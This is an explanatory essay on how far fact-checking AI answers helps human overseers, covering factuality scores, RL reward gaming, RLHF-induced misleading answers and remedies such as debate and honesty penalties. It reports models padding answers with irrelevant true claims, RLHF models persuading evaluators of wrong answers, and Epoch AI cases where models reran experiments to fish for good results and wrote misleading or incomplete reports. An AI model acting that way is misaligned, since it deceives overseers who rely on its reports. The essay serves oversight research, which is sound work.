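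The test measures how often a scoring method rates a true summary above a false one. A method that guessed would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over the four levels, the results were:

| Method | How it reads the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | One atomic fact at a time | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for an overall judgement | Whole text | 64.2% |
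| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Facts, plus the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, and a stronger model would not fix this, because each atomic fact in the false story is true. When judging the whole text, however, Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested in its family, scored 63.5% against 50.9% for the smallest, and today's leading models might do much better. The false stories also came from a language model, so the results may not carry over to misleading accounts that people write.

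Leaving out facts can mislead readers, just as reordering them can. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines what happens to the facts in a news article when several AI models discuss it. A model then judges whether the facts that survive the discussion would give a reader a significantly wrong understanding. Even when many facts survive, they can be misleading if caveats or counterevidence are lost.

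Splitting a sentence can cause the same kind of loss. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion in the work it covered for telling when splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserves truth might lose what the original sentence implied.

### Scoring the links between claims

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues developed alongside MontageLie, adds a check on the order of events. It sorts claims into events and descriptions, checks each one against the source, and compares the order of the events in the two texts:

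DoveScore = α × (share of events correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here α is the share of claims that are events. If a story has eight events and two descriptions, all true, α is 0.8. FActScore gives the story 1.00 whatever order the events are in. With a shuffle degree of 0.35, DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.72.

The method beat a single reading of the whole text by only one percentage point on average, and did slightly worse than the best whole-text model on the hardest level. This may be because the formula penalizes small ordering errors only lightly. Swapping two neighbouring events out of eight puts one of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the score only to 0.97, even if the swap reverses cause and effect.

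The order of events is also only one clue to whether one caused another. The hypothetical minister who implied that a tax cut had lowered unemployment put the two events in the right order. If both facts were right, DoveScore would give that statement a perfect score, even if the tax cut had not lowered unemployment.

Other methods add different kinds of links. *FactReasoner* (2025) estimates the probability that each claim is true, based on whether pieces of evidence support or contradict the claim and one another. Unlike FActScore, it does not assume that the source never contradicts itself. But it links claims to evidence, so it does not test whether an answer's conclusion follows from its claims. Rebboud and colleagues' rules for comparing causal links can also chain them, treating two "prevent" links in a row as a cause.

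Formal logic works well when a claim follows from its evidence by arithmetic. The survey of formal methods describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings using a program that solves logical constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) warns against using this approach for every claim, because a statement can follow logically from true premises and still lead people to infer something false.

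Researchers have also tested whether programs can detect bad reasoning from accurate data. For *When Verification Fails* (2026), a model wrote false claims about clinical trials, tables and charts by combining accurate observations incorrectly. The paper reports that programs can fail to reject such claims. The test excluded causal claims, so it leaves out much of the reasoning used in advice.

Language models may underuse a suitable verdict even when the prompt offers it. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) lets models label a claim "conflicting" if it is literally true but omits context that would change the impression it gives. The models used this verdict less often than the instructions called for.

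*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to grading reasoning. It scores the causal claims in an AI system's medical answers from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 1 if an unsupported causal claim distorts its conclusion or the action it proposes. To get a 5, it must consider plausible alternatives where needed and claim no more than the evidence permits. Unsupported causal claims affect the score even if nobody asked for an explanation. Under this rubric, the badly reasoned school answer would score 1 on causes despite its eight correct facts. To apply the rubric, though, graders need to know which alternative explanations are plausible.

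## What can fact verification tell an overseer about an AI answer, and what can it not?

The councillor deciding whether to close a school lacks the expertise to grade the AI system's reasoning but can look up facts. The practical question is how much that helps when the councillor has to act on the whole answer.

### The case for looking things up

An argument with a false premise doesn't support its conclusion, however good the reasoning. If enrolment at the school has not fallen, the councillor can reject the AI system's case for closure without knowing anything about education, though a better case might exist. True premises and good reasoning make separate contributions:

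P(argument is sound) = P(all premises are true) × P(conclusion follows, if they are)

Suppose the recommendation depends on five figures, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and the conclusion would follow from the right figures 60% of the time. The argument then has a 0.9⁵ × 0.6 ≈ 35% chance of being sound. If the councillor spends an hour or two confirming all five figures, the chance rises to 60%, but looking up more facts can't raise it further.

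Software can do much of this work cheaply. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of $4 per long answer for human checking. The paper's faster version of the VeriScore software checks an answer in under five seconds on average, compared with two minutes for the original. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with web search checked articles at an average cost of about 18 US cents each.

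Fact verification is also fairly reliable when it finds that the evidence supports a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Among the claims they labelled the same way, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. An overseer can mostly trust a "supported" verdict but should treat "unsupported" as a reason to look further.

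### What true facts leave open

For many questions, the facts are most of the answer. Someone who asks when a castle was built needs only the date. The councillor needs advice on how to get from enrolment and repair costs to a decision, and mistakes in such advice are likely to do the most harm.

Accurate facts are plausibly a sign of careful reasoning, as long as nobody has optimised the AI system for accurate facts alone. If a system gets the repair costs right, its forecast is probably better reasoned than that of a system that invented them. But once developers train a model on a factuality score, its facts can improve while its reasoning stays the same or gets worse, so accurate facts become weaker evidence of good reasoning.

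### Training on a factuality score

In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the *reward*. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a reward based on VeriScore:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims in the answer and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms cover accuracy, detail, and general quality, including relevance to the question. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count.

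The researchers then left out some of the terms to see what each one did. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
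| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GPT-4o gave its lowest ratings to the model with the most accurate and most detailed answers. That model had raised its score by adding true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model answering "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the quality term mostly fixed the problem but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

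Another shortcut to higher accuracy is to make fewer claims. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sample answers, accuracy rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality to its factuality reward, but also penalises excessive length.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. On Qwen3-8B, training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when VeriScore was the reward.

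Those are good results, but the reward treats anything the web pages don't contradict as correct. The badly reasoned answer about the school, with its eight right facts and two wrong causes, would get the full reward unless a web page explained why enrolment fell. The well-reasoned answer with the wrong inspection date would get nothing. Training on this reward would favour the first answer and do nothing to improve its forecast.

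Gains from this kind of training are also hard to reproduce. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. They then trained the same small model with each method. None of the resulting models was clearly more factual than the original, apart from one small gain and one misleading one. They could run only a tenth of the published training steps for the Meta method, so the comparison doesn't refute it.

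Measurements confirm that factuality scores give credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. About two fifths of the long answers from each method contained such claims. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied requests. The real drops are probably smaller, because the program that removed irrelevant claims was right about only 55% of the ones it removed.

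None of these papers measured whether the reasoning in the answers got worse, so they leave open whether errors move from facts into inferences. The nearest evidence comes from *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which sorted errors in image descriptions by how easily people caught them. Most people notice when a description calls a cloudy sky cloudless, but few can tell when it wrongly calls a boat wooden.

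Before training, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B gave wrong answers to 47% of the questions about errors people easily catch and 67% of those about errors people tend to miss. Training on accuracy alone cut these rates to 19% and 43%, but the rate for hard-to-catch errors went from 1.4 to 2.2 times the rate for easy ones. After training, an overseer would find fewer mistakes but would probably miss a larger share of those that remained.

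Pang and colleagues then made the penalty for a wrong answer larger when fewer people had caught the error. This cut wrong answers on the hard-to-catch questions to 35% without adding errors on the easy ones. In a blind test, ten people also spotted the remaining errors more readily than those of the untrained model. The same approach might work for bad inferences, but someone would first have to measure which ones people miss.

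### Training on human approval

If a factuality score covers only part of an answer, developers can ask people to judge the rest. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a reward model that imitates them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

The study used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known right answers. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often participants approved wrong answers.

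| Task | What the reward imitated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of answers to the same kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Evaluators' simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points overall, but their accuracy barely improved. Some persuasive answers contained invented statistics, which a look-up would have exposed. Others selectively quoted real sentences from the passage to support the wrong answer, or relied on a subtle causal fallacy. These could survive a check of every quotation. In one programming example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluators' first one.

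Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in this experiment. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passages, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. The training code also cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention the cuts.

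When Chandna and colleagues used full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward didn't rise at the expense of correctness. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not rerun the other two settings, including programming, or repeat the human study.

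The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Still, an overseer might face a situation like the flawed setup, where the judge hears an argument and cannot look anything up. Giving both the model and the judge the source text seems to have removed much of the incentive to bluff, which counts in favour of fact verification.

### Misinformation that looks easy to check

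Huang and colleagues tested how much work it takes to check deliberately false text. They made seven language models write misleading articles, using seven methods, several of which were designed to get past safeguards. Some articles were invented and others distorted real news stories. A language model then rated how checkable each article looked, how credible its sources seemed and how much work it would take to verify. These ratings measure appearance, because the model doing the rating looked nothing up.

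The invented articles scored 78% to 99% of the maximum for checkability, depending on the method. They were full of specific claims, often attributed to invented experts at real institutions such as the US Federal Reserve. The fact-checking agent found support for between 10% and 53% of their claims. It could not settle some of the others because that would have required an expert or unpublished data. A claim can therefore be specific enough for a claim-detection program to flag but still impossible for a checker to resolve.

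The distorted news stories are harder to detect with a factuality score. With one method, the agent found support for 82.7% of the claims in the distorted versions and about 96% in the originals. An overseer who accepted anything above 80% would often have accepted the distorted versions. Accurate material can carry a misleading message, as with the true vaccine headlines that Allen, Watts and Rand studied.

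Checking cost 12 times as much as writing on average, and 169 times as much for the cheapest model. At 18 cents an article, that matters to a platform screening millions of posts but hardly to a councillor checking one report. The models were writing misinformation on request, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary answers have the same problems.

### Research reports that were accurate and misleading

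Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, encountered the problem in work by AI models that nobody had asked to deceive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a better way of training language models, each with 3,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

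GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and reported the favourable results. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run in a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average.

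In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye said the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

A program that checked each sentence against the experiment's records would probably have passed most of the sentences. To find the problem, a reader had to ask how many runs the model had made and what the method added to them. Owen and Bye could answer both questions because they had the full record of the models' work, and they concluded that a person would need to check all such research carefully.

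### How far the comparison with journalism goes

Fact-checkers and factuality scores share a blind spot, because both often leave out the step from facts to a conclusion.

Fact-checkers can explain what they leave out, as the IFCN requires, and a reader who finds no rating on a politician's forecast knows that they haven't confirmed it. But a training reward is a single number, with no record of which parts of the answer went into it. VeriScore leaves out opinions and counts unproven causal claims as errors, while the reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues counts anything uncontradicted as correct. These choices teach the model different ways to treat uncertain material, even if nobody intended that.

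Another reason fact-checkers avoid judging arguments is to stay neutral. That reason hardly applies to the councillor, who asked for the advice and has to make the decision. An overseer who can tell that a forecast is weak can say so without seeming partisan.

AI systems give checkers some opportunities that politicians don't. A developer can require an AI system to list its premises and attach a probability to every forecast, which politicians rarely do. The overseer can also change one premise and ask again. If the system recommends closing a school whether enrolment has fallen by 30% or risen by 30%, the enrolment figures were not the reason for its recommendation.

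The premises an AI states may still differ from the ones it used, so they need testing too. When Epoch AI gave its task to the newer GPT-6 Astra, the model had probably seen the human method in its training data. It searched the code for the method's name and built on a partial version of the method, but never mentioned this in the write-up. The record of its work showed what it had done, but fact-checkers seldom have such a record of how a speech was written.

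### Remedies for each gap

An opponent with a reason to attack an inference can help an overseer judge it. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), on the same kind of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The judges could not read the passage, but they saw quotations that a program had confirmed were in it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. The baseline is weak because judges without help had little to go on, but the experiment shows fact verification and argument working together. In the school example, a system arguing against closure would have a strong reason to mention the redrawn catchment area.

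*Critique* is a simpler method in which a model lists the flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on such aids, except for one paper on critique, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches careless mistakes may do less well on an answer that training has made persuasive.

Forecasts need scoring after the event, with the Brier score or something like it, and the Metaculus tournaments show that this works for AI systems when the questions are precise and numerous. The councillor can't wait years to learn how the pupils did. A consistency check can find some errors immediately, because probabilities have to fit together. Suppose the AI system gives an 80% chance that the pupils will do as well at their new school. Asked separately, it gives a 50% chance that the new school will be overcrowded,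 a 90% chance that the pupils do as well if it isn't, and a 40% chance if it is. Those answers imply:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

At least one of the four probabilities must be wrong, but the check can't show which. A system could also pass the check with forecasts that are consistent but badly wrong, so the check can supplement a track record but not replace it.

The best available test of interpretation and open-ended judgement is probably to have a specialist grade the answer against a written standard. Epoch AI's staff graded AI systems on the staff's own regular tasks, such as planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, and that this kind of grading takes more work than most benchmarks.

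*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily verified results miss much of what research involves. In its two case studies, AI agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Expert grading can find failures that automatic checks miss, but it still requires experts, so it helps the councillor only if someone else has done the grading.

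The easiest remedy is to report what nobody checked. Amatya and colleagues show why a single score isn't enough. FAITH, one of the methods they tested, had the highest accuracy on biographies (37%) because it had learned to give answers of a few words, with an average of 0.6 claims each. On another set of questions, most of its answers contained no claims, so its accuracy was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were left out. The researchers recommend publishing two figures with any score: the number of claims and the share of questions a model declines to answer.

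Developers can also train a model to mark its own gaps. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. Its remedy is a penalty λ for wrong answers. If declining scores 0, a model that answers correctly with probability p gains by answering only when:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%, so developers can set it according to how serious a mistake would be. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with rewards of this kind. The models gave fewer wrong answers to multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy, but the method worked less well on open-ended questions. Both papers rely on questions with a known right answer, but there is no known right answer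 on whether to close the school.

A useful report to the councillor on the AI system's answer would give separate counts. It could list eight claims that the checker found support for, two causal claims that it found no evidence for or against, and the forecast and the recommendation, which it did not assess. Producing these counts would take no more work than calculating a score of 1.00, and the councillor could use them to decide which questions to put to an expert before the vote.
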